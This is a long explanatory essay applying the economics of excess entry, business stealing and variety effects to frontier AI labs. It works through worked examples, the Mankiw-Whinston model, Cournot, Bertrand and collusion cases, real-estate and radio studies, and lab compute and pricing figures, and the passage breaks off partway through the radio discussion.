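# Excess entry and business stealing among frontier AI labs

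## The labs, their fixed costs and what "too many firms" means

Economists say a market has excess entry when it holds more firms than would be best for society. One more competitor can therefore do harm, contrary to the common presumption that it can only help. The problem matters most where each firm must spend a great deal before it sells anything, as seems true of frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable AI models. Several of them each spend billions of dollars to produce models that do much the same work, such as writing software, answering questions and reading documents. In August 2026 SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, released Grok 4.6 and claimed that it matched the models of two rivals, OpenAI and Anthropic (Hall, 2026, *SpaceXAI releases Grok 4.6*). If the claim was right, anyone who wanted a model of that quality already had two to choose from. Would society have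 done better with fewer such companies, and the money spent on something else?

Rivalry lowers prices, and a third model may be good at things the first two do badly. There could be too many labs, too few, or about the right number, and determining which requires first defining the right number.

### A second bakery

Suppose a village has one bakery. The oven and the rent cost $200 a day however many loaves the baker sells, so they are a fixed cost. Flour and fuel add $1 per loaf, which is the marginal cost, or the cost of supplying one more unit. The baker charges $3 and sells 300 loaves a day, so $600 is left after flour and fuel, and $400 after the oven and the rent. The baker needs to charge more than marginal cost, because a price of $1 would leave nothing to pay for the oven and the rent.

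Profits of $400 a day attract a second baker, with an identical oven and an identical loaf. Competition brings the price down to $2.50, the village buys 340 loaves instead of 300, and the two bakers split the trade. Each sells 170 loaves at $1.50 above marginal cost, which brings in $255. After paying $200 for the oven and the rent, each keeps $55. If a third baker entered and the price fell to $2.25, with sales rising to 360 loaves, each would make $150 above marginal cost, which wouldn't cover the $200 fixed cost. So entry stops at two. Economists call this free entry, meaning that firms keep entering until one more would make a loss.

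Whether the village has gained depends on total surplus, which is what buyers gain (the worth of the bread to them, less what they pay) plus what the firms earn after paying all their costs. The price cut on the first 300 loaves moves $150 a day from the bakers to the buyers and adds nothing to the total. The 40 extra loaves add $70 a day, because buyers value them at about $2.75 each on average and they cost $1 each to make. But the second bakery's oven and rent cost $200 a day. Total surplus is therefore $130 a day lower with two bakeries than with one, even though the newcomer makes a profit and the buyers are better off. The problem is that 130 of the newcomer's 170 loaves are sales that the first baker used to make. This is called business stealing, and the newcomer doesn't count the first baker's loss when working out its own profit.

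The social optimum is the number of firms that gives the highest total surplus, which in this village is one. This definition assumes that the planner can't set prices. An all-powerful planner would keep one bakery, order it to sell at $1 and pay for the oven out of taxes. In *Free entry and social inefficiency*, Mankiw and Whinston (1986) instead considered a planner who chooses how many firms enter but not what they charge. They justified this limit with the economist F. M. Scherer's point that firms break no law when they avoid price cuts only because each expects the others to retaliate, provided each decides alone. They proved that when price exceeds marginal cost and each entrant reduces its rivals' output, free entry in a market for identical products tends to bring in more firms than this planner would choose.

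That result depends on the bakers selling identical products. Suppose instead that the second baker sells rye bread, which nobody in the village could buy before, and that having the choice is worth more than $130 a day to the villagers on top of everything counted so far. The second oven is then worth its cost. An entrant with something new to offer creates a gain that it does not fully collect in its price, which economists call the variety effect. Where the effect is strong enough, free entry brings in too few firms.

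Total surplus counts only the gains to buyers and firms, so it leaves out externalities, which are costs or benefits that fall on people outside the decision. For example, bakers' ovens sometimes set fire to thatched roofs. The neighbours bear that risk whether or not they buy bread, and a baker who thinks only of profit ignores it when deciding whether to open.

### What a lab pays for, and what it sells

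A lab's fixed costs are mostly research. Denain and Wu (2026) describe the steps in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, an analysis for the research group Epoch AI. The lab runs experiments at various scales to find out which ideas work, generates synthetic data (training material that a computer produces), and trains some models that it never releases. It then does the final training run, which produces the model it releases. During pre-training, the first stage of this run, the model learns to predict enormous quantities of text. During post-training, the lab trains it to follow instructions and work through problems. At the three companies that Denain and Wu examined, final runs took less than a quarter of spending on computing for research and development. The fixed cost of a frontier model is therefore several times the cost of its final run, which is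 what people usually mean by the cost of training it.

The lab then sells the finished model in two main ways. People and businesses buy subscriptions to a chatbot or coding assistant, typically for a flat monthly fee, and many more use a free version. Software developers buy access through an API (application programming interface), which lets their programs send requests to the model and receive its answers. API customers pay by the token, a fragment of text that averages somewhat less than a word. Amazon charges $1 per million tokens sent to its new model Ergo and $3 per million tokens the model writes, according to *Amazon Unveils Ergo, Its First Open-Weights AI Model for Coding Agents* (Faisal, 2026). *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026), a study of token prices, reports that OpenAI charged $60 per million tokens when it opened its first language model API in 2020, and that the market has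 since grown to dozens of sellers and hundreds of models.

Experiments and the final training run are fixed costs because they cost the same whether the model serves a thousand people or a billion. Researchers' salaries are more or less fixed too. The cost of inference, the computing that answers customers' requests, grows with use. *AI Token Futures Market* (2026) describes training as a one-time fixed cost and inference as an ongoing marginal cost. The distinction is right, but "one-time" is misleading, because labs pay for training again with every generation of models. If a lab stopped training new models, its competitors would overtake its best one within months.

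Chips don't fit neatly into fixed or marginal costs, because the same hardware can train a model one month and serve customers the next. OpenAI divided its computing about evenly between the two in 2025. A company that has already bought its chips pays little beyond power and upkeep to run them. *Memory Scarcity, Open Models, and the Restructuring of the AI Industry, 2026-2030* (2026) therefore separates the full cost of inference, which spreads the purchase price over the hardware's life, from the marginal cost, which leaves out the purchase price once it is sunk (spent and unrecoverable). Labs that rent can end up in a similar position through long contracts. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of Anthropic's financial disclosure to investors, Mowshowitz (2026) put the company's commitments to buy computing at roughly $800 billion. Much of that computing will serve customers,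 but Anthropic will owe the money even if demand falls short. When every chip is busy, marginal cost jumps because serving another customer requires a new chip.

If there is one lab too many, another lab can still use the data centres it built. In 2026, for example, SpaceXAI agreed to rent an entire data centre, Colossus 1, to Anthropic, a direct competitor. But no other lab can reuse the computing time that a lab has already spent on experiments and training runs.

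On average, labs seem to charge more than marginal cost. Epoch AI estimated that Anthropic took in $4.5 billion in 2025 and spent $2.7 billion on inference. The remainder, about 40 cents per dollar of sales, did not cover the $4.1 billion it spent training its models. Epoch AI calls these figures somewhat speculative because they rest on press reports of the company's projections. The margin also varies by user. A heavy user on a flat subscription can cost more to serve than the fee, and a free user pays nothing. Profits attract new firms, and by the third quarter of 2026 Anthropic had revenue of $16.8 billion and an adjusted operating margin of 11%, on the numbers Mowshowitz gives.

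### The frontier labs at the end of 2026

The usual starting point is a list of five labs. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates each lab's total computing power for research, training and inference at the end of 2025, measured in Nvidia H100 equivalents.

| Lab | Models | H100 equivalents, December 2025 | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT | 1.74 million | 1.25 to 2.19 million |
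| Google DeepMind | Gemini | 1.58 million | 1.01 to 2.55 million |
| Anthropic | Claude | 1.19 million | 0.84 to 1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | Muse | 1.00 million | 0.61 to 1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI | Grok | 0.62 million | 0.55 to 0.70 million |

OpenAI and Anthropic are standalone companies and own very little of the hardware they use. The other three labs are part of larger firms. SpaceXAI began as xAI and now belongs to the rocket company SpaceX. Musk said on 4 October 2026 that the lab would become SpaceXSI, after President Trump called for a shift to the term "Super Intelligence" (Chu, 2026, *Elon Musk rebrands SpaceXAI following Trump directive*).

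These five are listed for their computing power. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) warns that they do not necessarily have the best models. Two of them, Meta and SpaceXAI, had narrowed the gap with OpenAI and Anthropic considerably by August 2026 but were still behind, according to a fund manager and a Meta employee who spoke to Axios for *Musk and Zuck make AI comebacks* (2026). In its review of 2025, the newsletter Interconnects counted only four substantive providers of closed models, which customers can use only through a company's own service.

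Amazon is the newest arrival. On 1 December 2026 it released Ergo, an open-weight model, meaning that anyone can download its trained parameters and run it. The team behind it was eleven months old, although Amazon had earlier sold closed models under the name Nova. How close Ergo comes to the frontier depends on the test. In the results that Amazon (2026) published, it edges past OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on one public coding benchmark, 74% to 71%, and falls far behind it on a set of scientific computing tasks, 21% to 68%. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured the distance in time instead, by asking how long ago a closed model first reached the same score. On 3 December Ergo was 177 days behind. (Amazon is also one of Anthropic's main suppliers of computing, so it now competes with its own tenant.)

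The open-weight model closest to the frontier, 93 days behind, was Kimi K3.1 Pro from Moonshot, a Chinese company. Epoch AI names six notable Chinese developers: Moonshot, DeepSeek, Alibaba, ByteDance, MiniMax and Z.ai (also known as Zhipu). Most of them publish open weights, and *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) lists Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Zhipu among the main examples, along with Meta. Fortune (2026) reported that when Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026, many observers, including Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, had thought a Chinese model of that quality was at least six months away. But Epoch AI estimates in *Leading AI companies* that China's six leading AI firms have about a tenth of the combined AI revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic.

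Developers such as Mistral in France and the chipmaker Nvidia are further behind, and Epoch AI could not say in May how large Microsoft's own effort was. The count of frontier labs therefore ranges from four, if it includes only the established sellers of closed models, to about a dozen, if it includes everyone from OpenAI down to the six Chinese developers. Ranking individual models doesn't give a clearer cut-off. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports that on 1 September 2026 the four highest-scoring models on one widely used index were closed and the next four were open. The best open model was three points behind the leader, at 60% of the price.

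### Wasted capital and added danger

People who complain that there are too many labs may mean that capital is being wasted because an additional lab costs more than it adds to total surplus. Or they may be concerned about harm to people who neither built the models nor bought them, whether because criminals misuse a model or because a model behaves in ways its makers failed to prevent.

W(N) is total surplus when there are N labs, and H(N) is the expected harm to outsiders. One more lab wastes capital if W(N+1) is less than W(N), and it adds danger if H(N+1) is greater than H(N). Neither inequality implies the other. A planner who cared about both surplus and harm would want another lab only if it raised W by more than it raised H.

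Whether an additional lab wastes money and whether it adds danger are separate questions. Two labs could repeat each other's experiments for years under strict precautions, wasting money but hurting nobody. A new lab could find uses that its rivals had missed and be worth what its customers pay, yet still lead the whole industry to spend less time on testing. It could also lower the danger if it were unusually careful and the others copied its methods. Anthropic's filing shows why the worry about rivalry is reasonable. As Mowshowitz reads it, the company will slow development only as part of an industry-wide arrangement, and it expects to lose to its rivals if it fails to get AI to improve AI. A company without rivals could not give that reason for going faster, though it might find others.

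The right list of labs also depends on the complaint. If the concern is wasted capital, the firms that matter are those that spend the most and take the most sales from one another, chiefly the five labs with the largest computing budgets. A small developer with little revenue adds little to total spending, though its free model may still take customers from the others. If the concern is danger, the list should include anyone who can build or release a model capable of serious harm, however small. That includes small open-weight developers, which cannot recall models people have already downloaded. A merger between two of the five could avoid a great deal of duplicated research without reducing the danger from those small developers.

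## How free entry brings in too many firms

The second bakery lowered total surplus in the village, but with different prices and costs it could have raised it. Economists took about a decade to work out how general the problem is. Michael Spence showed in 1976 that free entry can bring in too few firms when each sells a slightly different product. In *A Welfare Analysis of Barriers to Entry* (1980), von Weizsäcker built two models in which society could gain by giving existing firms more protection from newcomers. In *Scale Economies, Imperfect Competition, and Public Policy* (1984), Martin Perry found that free entry tends to bring in too many firms when products are identical.

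When Mankiw and Whinston wrote in 1986, many economists still presumed that free entry was desirable. They thought this was partly because nobody had clearly explained the exceptions, and they explained them with one short equation that covers many kinds of competition. A year later, *Entry Barriers and Economic Welfare* (Suzumura and Kiyono, 1987) reached the same conclusion about a planner who controls only entry, and extended it to a planner who also makes firms sell at marginal cost.

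### The model and its key equation

Firms in Mankiw and Whinston's model act in two stages. First, a large number of identical firms each decide whether to enter, and those that do pay a fixed cost, K. Then the N firms that entered compete. The model leaves open how they do it: they might undercut one another, choose how much to produce, or collude. All that matters is the result, which is that each firm produces an amount q, and that q depends on N. If P is the price at which buyers take everything the firms produce, and c(q) is the cost of producing q, each firm's profit is

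π(N) = Pq − c(q) − K

Mankiw and Whinston made three assumptions about how the competition turns out:

1. Total output, Nq, rises as more firms enter, up to some limit.
2. Output per firm, q, falls as more firms enter. This is business stealing.
3. Price is never below marginal cost, written c′.

The village met all of them when the second baker arrived.

To find how total surplus changes as firms enter, it helps to treat N as a number that can rise by small amounts, and to write dq/dN for the change in each firm's output as N rises. (Since output per firm falls, dq/dN is negative.) One more firm adds its own output, q, but the N firms already there cut theirs, so total output changes by q + N(dq/dN). Buyers value each extra unit at the price, P. On the cost side, the newcomer spends c(q) on production and K on entry, while the others save c′ on every unit they no longer make. Putting these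 together gives

W′(N) = P(q + N dq/dN) − c(q) − N c′(dq/dN) − K

where W′(N) is the change in total surplus from one more firm. Three of the pieces, Pq − c(q) − K, are the newcomer's profit. Collecting the rest gives

W′(N) = π(N) + N(P − c′)(dq/dN)

So society gains the newcomer's profit minus the value lost because other firms produce less. Each lost unit was worth P to a buyer and cost c′ to make, so society loses P − c′ on each one. The business-stealing term is therefore negative whenever price is above marginal cost and output per firm falls. The newcomer considers only its own profit, π(N). The fall in price doesn't appear in the equation because, as in the village, it only moves money from sellers to buyers.

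The equation gives nearly the right answer for the village. The newcomer made a profit of $55 a day and took sales of 130 loaves a day from the first baker. At $1.50 above marginal cost, those sales come to $195, so the equation gives a loss of $140 a day. The true loss was $130. The equation is exact only for a very small addition to the number of firms, and a whole bakery isn't small. The calculation uses the new price of $2.50 for the 40 extra loaves, but buyers valued them at about $2.75 on average, which accounts for the other $10.

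Suppose the market already has the socially optimal number of firms. At that number W′(N) is zero, because one more firm would neither raise nor lower total surplus. The business-stealing term is negative, so π(N) must be positive to balance it. Firms are therefore still making a profit at the point where entry should stop, and that profit attracts another firm. Each entrant lowers the price and every firm's sales, so profit keeps falling until it reaches zero and entry ends, with more firms in the market than is optimal.

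### When the bias disappears

The business-stealing term is a product, so it is zero if either P − c′ or dq/dN is zero. If firms sell at marginal cost, the output a newcomer displaces was worth only what it cost to make, so society loses nothing when it disappears. If rivals' output doesn't fall, the newcomer displaces nothing. In both cases the newcomer's profit equals its contribution to society, and free entry brings in the right number of firms. If entry led rivals to produce more, free entry would bring in too few.

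Labs seem to charge more than marginal cost on average. If a new lab with the same costs as Anthropic won a dollar of Anthropic's sales by offering an identical service, it would have about 40 cents left after paying for inference, which it would put towards its own training runs. Society would gain nothing, because the customer already had the service.

The case for business stealing is weaker when computing is scarce. If a lab has more requests than its chips can handle, it can lose a customer to a newcomer and use the freed computing to serve another. Its output doesn't fall, so dq/dN is close to zero. The price may also be near the true marginal cost, which rises sharply once every chip is busy. A newcomer that brings its own chips adds to the industry's supply. But if it gets them by outbidding another lab, that lab has fewer, and the business stealing occurs in the market for chips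 instead of the market for AI services.

### How many too many?

The equation gives the direction of the error but not its size, which depends on how firms compete. Mankiw and Whinston worked out the case of Cournot competition, in which each firm chooses how much to produce, taking its rivals' output as given, and the price settles at the level where buyers will purchase the total. Labs do something similar when they decide how many chips to install for their customers and then charge as much as those customers will pay for the capacity.

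Suppose the price is P = a − bQ, where Q is total output. Nobody buys at a price of a, and each extra unit on the market lowers the price by b. Marginal cost is a constant, c. A firm that sells one more unit earns P − c on it but lowers the price of the q units it was already selling, which costs it bq. It therefore expands until P − c = bq. With N identical firms Q is Nq, and solving for q gives

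q = (a − c) / b(N + 1)

The gap between price and marginal cost is then (a − c)/(N + 1). Multiplying the two, each firm earns (a − c)²/b(N + 1)² before paying its fixed cost. Firms enter until that amount equals K, so under free entry

(N + 1)² = (a − c)² / bK

For the social optimum, W′(N) has to be zero. Adding the business-stealing term to profit turns the square into a cube, because W′(N) works out at (a − c)²/b(N + 1)³ − K. At the optimum, then,

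(N + 1)³ = (a − c)² / bK

Both formulas have the same right-hand side, and reaching a given number takes a larger N by squaring than by cubing. If the best number of firms is three, seven enter. If it is five, thirteen enter, and if it is eight, twenty-six enter.

To measure the loss from the extra firms, let a − c and b equal 1 and K equal 1/64. The optimum is then three firms, but free entry brings in seven. The market would yield its maximum surplus, 0.5, if firms sold at marginal cost and paid nothing to enter. The table shows how the actual surplus is split between buyers and firms.

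| Firms | Price above marginal cost | Buyers' gain | All firms' profit | Total surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.125 | 0.234 | 0.359 |
| 2 | 0.333 | 0.222 | 0.191 | 0.413 |
| 3 | 0.250 | 0.281 | 0.141 | 0.422 |
| 4 | 0.200 | 0.320 | 0.098 | 0.418 |
| 5 | 0.167 | 0.347 | 0.061 | 0.408 |
| 6 | 0.143 | 0.367 | 0.029 | 0.396 |
| 7 | 0.125 | 0.383 | 0.000 | 0.383 |

Going from three firms to seven adds four fixed costs, which total 0.0625. The lower price leads people to buy more, and the extra purchases are worth 0.0234 more than they cost to produce. The net loss is 0.039, or 7.8% of the maximum possible 0.5.

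Buyers gain from every entrant, so a government that cared only about customers would welcome all seven firms and probably want an eighth. The case against the last four depends on counting firms' profits as part of society's gain, which is harder to accept when a few shareholders collect the profits and the whole public buys the product. Seven firms are worse than three but still better than one, so evidence of too many firms does not justify a monopoly. Small departures from the optimum of three also matter little, since with two firms or four the loss is under 2% of potential surplus.

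The loss also shrinks as fixed costs become small relative to the market. It is about 5% of potential surplus where the optimum is five firms and 3.8% where it is eight, even though the number of excess firms keeps growing. Mankiw and Whinston proved that the loss approaches zero as the fixed cost K does, provided that price approaches marginal cost as firms multiply. Excess entry is therefore a minor concern in trades with low fixed costs, such as window cleaning. This reassurance doesn't extend to AI, because a frontier lab has to spend billions before it sells anything. Growth in demand won't necessarily help either. If the market doubles and the cost of building a competitive model doubles too, (a − c)²/bK doesn't change, and neither does the proportion of potential surplus lost.

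If linear Cournot competition with free entry had produced the five labs with the largest computing budgets, the best number under the formulas would be two or three, and the loss would be roughly 5% to 8% of potential surplus. If it had produced a dozen, the best number would be five. These figures illustrate how large a correction the theory can imply when every lab sells the same thing, entry has finished, and the last lab in just breaks even. They are not good evidence that there are two or three labs too many, because they depend on those assumptions.

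### When firms don't compete on price

If the same firms collude and keep the price at the monopoly level, total output no longer rises when a firm enters, so buyers gain nothing and each newcomer takes all its sales from the others. (This relaxes the assumption that entry raises output, but the logic is the same.) One firm would be best, since any others only repeat the fixed cost. But firms keep entering until fixed costs use up the collusive profit. With K at 1/64, sixteen firms enter, and society loses 47% of potential surplus. Mankiw and Whinston calculated that the loss approaches 50% as K becomes small, so lowering the cost of entry doesn't solve the problem when the price doesn't fall.

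The best-known attempt to measure this kind of waste concerns American estate agents, who typically charged 6% of a house's price, whatever the price was. In *Applied Competitive Analysis*, his MIT lecture notes, Autor argues that collusion is the only plausible explanation for such a uniform rate, and that agents can enforce it through a shared database that displays the commission on each sale. When house prices double, so does the fee, though the work of selling a house probably doesn't. If no new agents entered, sellers would just pay more to the existing ones, which is perhaps unfair but not wasteful. The waste comes from people leaving other useful work to compete for the same number of sales.

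Hsieh and Moretti (2002), in *Can Free Entry be Inefficient?*, tested this on 282 metropolitan areas. Expensive cities may have grander houses that take more effort to sell, so they compared the same cities over time and used only the differences in housing costs that came from the price of land. Where land became more expensive, a larger share of people worked as real estate agents, each agent sold fewer houses per hour worked, and agents' real wages stayed the same.

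*The Tragedy of the Commission* (Hsieh, 2005) illustrates the pattern with two cities. In 1980 a house cost about $100,000 in both Boston and Minneapolis, and the average agent sold six a year in Boston and seven in Minneapolis. By 1990 the price had doubled in Boston but not changed in Minneapolis, and the average agent sold 3.3 houses a year in Boston and 6.6 in Minneapolis. At a 6% commission, that comes to $39,600 per agent in both cities, even though Boston's homeowners paid twice as much per sale.

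Agents spent much of the difference looking for clients. They knocked on doors, telephoned strangers, and gave away pumpkins at Halloween and notepads with their picture on them. Hsieh found that agents spent more of their time on this in cities that had more agents. *Competition in the Real Estate Brokerage Industry* (2007), a joint report by the two American competition authorities, the FTC and DOJ, gives estimates of the total waste in 1990 that range from $1.1 billion to $8.2 billion. The top figure is about half of everything the agents earned that year. The range is wide because it is hard to say how many agents a city needs.

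Critics have questioned whether the commission was fixed. Hahn (2005) noted that the average rate fell from about 6.1% to 5.1% between 1991 and 2004. But the theory only requires that the rate fall too slowly to offset rising house prices, which seems to have happened. The FTC and DOJ found that the inflation-adjusted fee on a typical sale rose by almost 25% after 1998, despite the lower rate. Sales per agent fell by 20% between 2000 and 2005.

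A better objection is that the extra agents may have given better service. Hsieh and Moretti conceded that they could not rule this out entirely. They found that buyers in cities with rising prices spent only slightly longer searching, and that houses sold faster, which might reflect hard-working agents or just keen buyers. But in Greater Boston, Barwick and Pathak (2015) found in *The Costs of Free Entry* that new agents lowered the average quality of service. Using a model of agents' decisions to enter and leave the business, they estimated that halving the commission would let each agent sell 73% more houses and save consumers about $2 billion.

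So entry can use up profits in practice as well as in theory. How far this applies to AI depends mainly on whether prices fall when a lab enters. Token prices, unlike estate agents' 6% commission, have fallen steeply since 2020. Labs would be more like estate agents if they stopped undercutting one another and instead competed for the same customers through advertising, free trials and sales staff.

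### When firms compete too hard

Now suppose the two bakers sell identical loaves, and everyone in the village buys from whichever is cheaper, even by a cent. Each baker undercuts the other until the price reaches marginal cost. Economists call this Bertrand competition. That price leaves nothing to pay for the ovens, so a second baker who foresees the price war stays away, and the first remains a monopolist.

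A price war between two firms might have been better for society than a monopoly. With the same demand and costs as before, a single firm yields a total surplus of 0.359. Two firms selling at marginal cost would yield 0.469, even after paying for the second firm's entry. Free entry therefore brings in one firm too few, and the loss is 22% of potential surplus. Mankiw and Whinston showed that this loss approaches 25% as the entry cost K becomes small. A planner who wanted two firms would have to pay them to enter, because both would lose money once they had.

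The three kinds of conduct lead to very different results from the same demand curve and the same fixed cost of 1/64:

| How firms behave | Firms under free entry | Best number | Loss, as share of potential surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| They collude on price | 16 | 1 | 47% |
| Each chooses its output (Cournot) | 7 | 3 | 8% |
| Each undercuts the others (Bertrand) | 1 | 2 | 22% |

Anyone who argues that there are too many labs is therefore assuming something about how labs set prices, even if they don't say so. Fierce price competition among near-identical models would be evidence against excess entry, since it leaves little profit for another entrant, but only if labs expected that competition when they entered. A lab that spent billions on training in the hope of high margins, and then faced a price war, may still have been an excess entrant.

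### One firm too few

Bertrand competition seems to contradict the theorem, and so does a simpler case. If only a monopolist could sell a product, and its profit before fixed costs would be 80% of K, no firm enters. But if demand is a straight line, buyers would have gained half as much as the monopolist's profit before fixed costs, or 40% of K, bringing the total benefit to 120% of K. Society goes without a product whose benefit exceeds its cost because the seller can't collect all of that benefit.

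The calculus doesn't cover these cases because it lets N rise by fractions of a firm. Mankiw and Whinston therefore proved a second version of the result for whole numbers of firms. Under the same three assumptions, free entry can bring in fewer firms than the social optimum, but at most one fewer.

The proof is easiest to follow when marginal cost is constant. Suppose the best number of firms is six. The extra output that the sixth firm brings to the market must then be worth at least its fixed cost, after subtracting production costs. Buyers value each extra unit at no more than the price when there were five firms. The extra output is also less than each of the five was producing, because the sixth firm takes some of its sales from them. Each of the five must therefore have been earning at least the fixed cost above its production costs, so at least five firms will enter. The sixth might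 not, because its own entry lowers the price it receives.

Being one firm short would hardly matter in a market with hundreds of firms, but it can matter a great deal in a market with one or two, as Bertrand competition shows. According to Mankiw and Whinston, Perry's simulations of Cournot competition with a range of demand and cost curves suggest that restricting the number of firms to whole numbers makes an important difference only when free entry brings in one or two firms.

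If the five labs sold identical products and the three assumptions held, the best number of labs could be anything from one to six, so there could be as many as four too many but at most one too few. But five may be the wrong number to use. Some customers need the most capable model available for a particular task, and perhaps only one or two labs can supply it at any given moment. The lack of another competitor could hurt those customers, even if the industry as a whole had more labs than it needed.

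### Controlling prices as well as entry

Mankiw and Whinston assumed that a firm's marginal cost never falls as it produces more. That might not be true of AI, if a busy data centre can answer each request more cheaply than a quiet one. In *Free entry versus socially optimal entry*, Amir, De Castro and Koutsougeras (2014) studied Cournot competition and allowed marginal cost to fall to a limited extent as output grows. They showed that if newcomers take business from existing firms, free entry still brings in at least as many firms as a planner who controls only entry would choose, and in one example exactly as many. If newcomers instead lead existing firms to produce more, free entry always brings in too few.

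They also compared free entry with the choice of a planner who controls both production and entry, and found a stronger result. Free entry brings in more firms than this planner wants, whether or not there is any business stealing. When marginal cost is constant, one firm can supply everybody at marginal cost, so there is no reason to pay for a second. A planner who controls only entry tolerates extra firms because they are the only way to lower the price.

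In the Cournot example, the all-powerful planner would have one firm sell at marginal cost, for a total surplus of 0.484. The planner who can only limit entry achieves 0.422 with three firms, and free entry achieves 0.383 with seven. Choosing the right number of firms therefore recovers 0.039 of the 0.102 lost under free entry, and the remaining 0.0625 can't be recovered as long as firms set their own prices and output. On these numbers, a government that only limited the number of labs would leave most of the lost surplus unrecovered.

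Controlling prices alone isn't enough either. *Entry, Exit, and Technological Progress in Markov-Perfect Duopoly* (2026) models a market with room for at most two firms, in which demand grows and firms' costs fall over time. Even if a regulator removes the firms' market power over prices, welfare losses remain because the firms still choose strategically when to enter and leave. The model's ideal planner starts a firm before demand has matured, so that costs begin to fall sooner, but waits for a much larger market than private firms do before adding a second. By that standard, free entry can bring the first firm too late and the second too early, and counting the firms on any one date would not reveal that the first came too late.

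### Firms that are not alike

The firms in all of these models are identical, or nearly so, at the start. Real labs differ in what they pay for chips and how efficiently they use them, which can make excess entry worse. *Transparency and Control in Platforms for Networked Markets* (2019) describes how a newcomer with high marginal costs can raise the total cost of production, because some of what it sells replaces output that its rivals would have made more cheaply. The industry then pays an additional fixed cost and also spends more to produce some of its existing output.

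*On excessive entry in Bayes‐Cournot oligopoly* (Bisceglia, Padilla and colleagues, 2024) studies firms that each know only their own marginal cost. It finds that a modest cost of entry raises total welfare and, on average, even raises output, presumably because it deters the highest-cost firms. Training a frontier model already costs far more than that, so the finding is a better argument against making entry free than for making it more expensive.

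Other changes to the model can reverse the result. Mukherjee (2010), in *Social efficiency of entry with market leaders*, found that free entry could bring in either too many firms or too few when one leader commits to its output before the others enter. Janjgava, in *Free Entry and Social Efficiency under Unknown Demand Parameters*, reached a similar conclusion about firms that must decide whether to enter without knowing how strong demand will be. AI labs are much like these firms, because they commit to data centres and training runs years before they learn what customers will pay. The same number of labs may turn out to be too many if demand is weak or too few if it is strong.

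## Whether new entrants take customers or add them

The case for excess entry is strongest when every firm sells the same product, but AI models differ. One writes better code, another answers faster, and a third costs a tenth as much. A new lab could justify its training costs by offering buyers something different. Whether it does depends on how much buyers gain from its models beyond what they pay, and on how many of its customers would otherwise have bought from a rival.

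### What variety adds to the equation

Mankiw and Whinston brought variety into their equation by adopting Spence's description of buyers. Each product contributes an amount f(q) to a running total, where q is the quantity sold, and the benefit buyers get from everything on the market is

G[f(q₁) + f(q₂) + … + f(q_N)]

The function f flattens as q grows, because a villager's tenth rye loaf of the month is worth less than the first. A hundred loaves are therefore worth more if half are rye than if all are white. G flattens too, so each additional kind of bread makes the others somewhat less valuable.

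A product's price is what buyers would give for one more unit of it, which is G′f′(q). The same steps as for identical products then lead to

W′(N) = π(N) + N(P − c′)(dq/dN) + G′[f(q) − f′(q)q]

The equation still includes the newcomer's profit and the business-stealing loss. The new last term is the variety effect, which is the difference between what the newcomer's product is worth to buyers, G′f(q), and what they pay for it, G′f′(q)q. They pay less than it is worth because the firm charges the same price for every unit, and that price equals the value of the unit buyers want least. If f were a straight line, all units would be worth the same and the term would be zero, leaving the equation for identical products.

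Suppose the last lab to enter just breaks even, so π is zero. Society gains from its entry if buyers gain more, beyond what they pay, than rivals lose in margin. If the new lab took all its sales from rivals with Anthropic's estimated margin of about 40% after inference costs, those rivals would lose about 40 cents for every dollar it sold. For its entry to be worthwhile, its customers would have to gain more than that, beyond what they pay, on each dollar they spent.

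Economists use diversion ratios to describe where a product's sales come from. If 30% of a new lab's sales would otherwise have gone to OpenAI, its diversion ratio from OpenAI is 30%. Sales that a lab takes from its own older models don't count as business stealing, because the lab bears that loss itself and can account for it when deciding whether to release a new model.

Spence used the function f(q) = q^β, with β between zero and one, and assumed that each firm ignores its own small effect on G′. A firm then collects a fraction β of the benefit its product brings, and its margin is 1 − β of its price. A 40% margin means that β is 0.6. Buyers therefore get $1.67 of benefit (1/0.6) for each dollar they spend, 67 cents of which the firm doesn't collect. Even if a newcomer takes all its sales from rivals, the rivals lose only 40 cents of margin per dollar of those sales. Mankiw and Whinston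 report that the variety effect outweighs business stealing whatever the value of β, so free entry always brings in too few firms. But this function makes the first few units of any new product enormously valuable, which is a strong assumption for a sixth chatbot.

Now suppose the value of each further unit of a product falls in a straight line. A firm that chooses its output in the same way sets a margin equal to the drop in value between its first unit and its last. Buyers keep the triangle between that line and the price, which is half the firm's total margin. With a 40% margin, buyers keep only 20 cents per dollar of sales, so entry is excessive whenever more than half of the newcomer's sales come from rivals. The table gives society's gain or loss, in cents per dollar of the newcomer's sales, when the newcomer just breaks even and every firm's margin is 40%.

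| Share of sales taken from rivals | Margin that rivals lose | Net result, Spence's function | Net result, straight line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 8 | +59 | +12 |
| 50% | 20 | +47 | 0 |
| 80% | 32 | +35 | −12 |
| 100% | 40 | +27 | −20 |

The shape of demand can therefore determine whether too many or too few firms enter, even when margins and diversion are the same. Mankiw and Whinston also found a function for which business stealing always leads to too many firms. They cite 1981 work by Koenker and Perry, who kept Spence's function but changed how firms expect their rivals to react, and that change alone produced too many firms in some cases. Theory can't settle which outcome occurs in a market with varied products, so economists have tried to measure it.

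### Too many radio stations

*Free Entry and Social Inefficiency in Radio Broadcasting* (Berry and Waldfogel, 1999) was the first attempt to estimate the loss. Radio suits this because a station's costs hardly depend on how many people listen. Stations earn money by selling listeners' attention to advertisers. Berry and Waldfogel first counted only the gains to stations and advertisers, because listeners pay nothing and so leave no record of how much they value the programmes.

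"Free Entry and Social Inefficiency in Radio Broadcasting" uses data on listening, advertising prices and the number of stations in 135 American metropolitan areas to estimate how much an additional station adds to total listening. In its model, each person chooses between the stations and doing something else. A parameter σ, between zero and one, determines where a new station's audience comes from. If σ is zero, the station draws proportionally from everyone, including the roughly 85% of people who aren't listening to radio at a given moment. If σ is one, all its listeners come from other stations.

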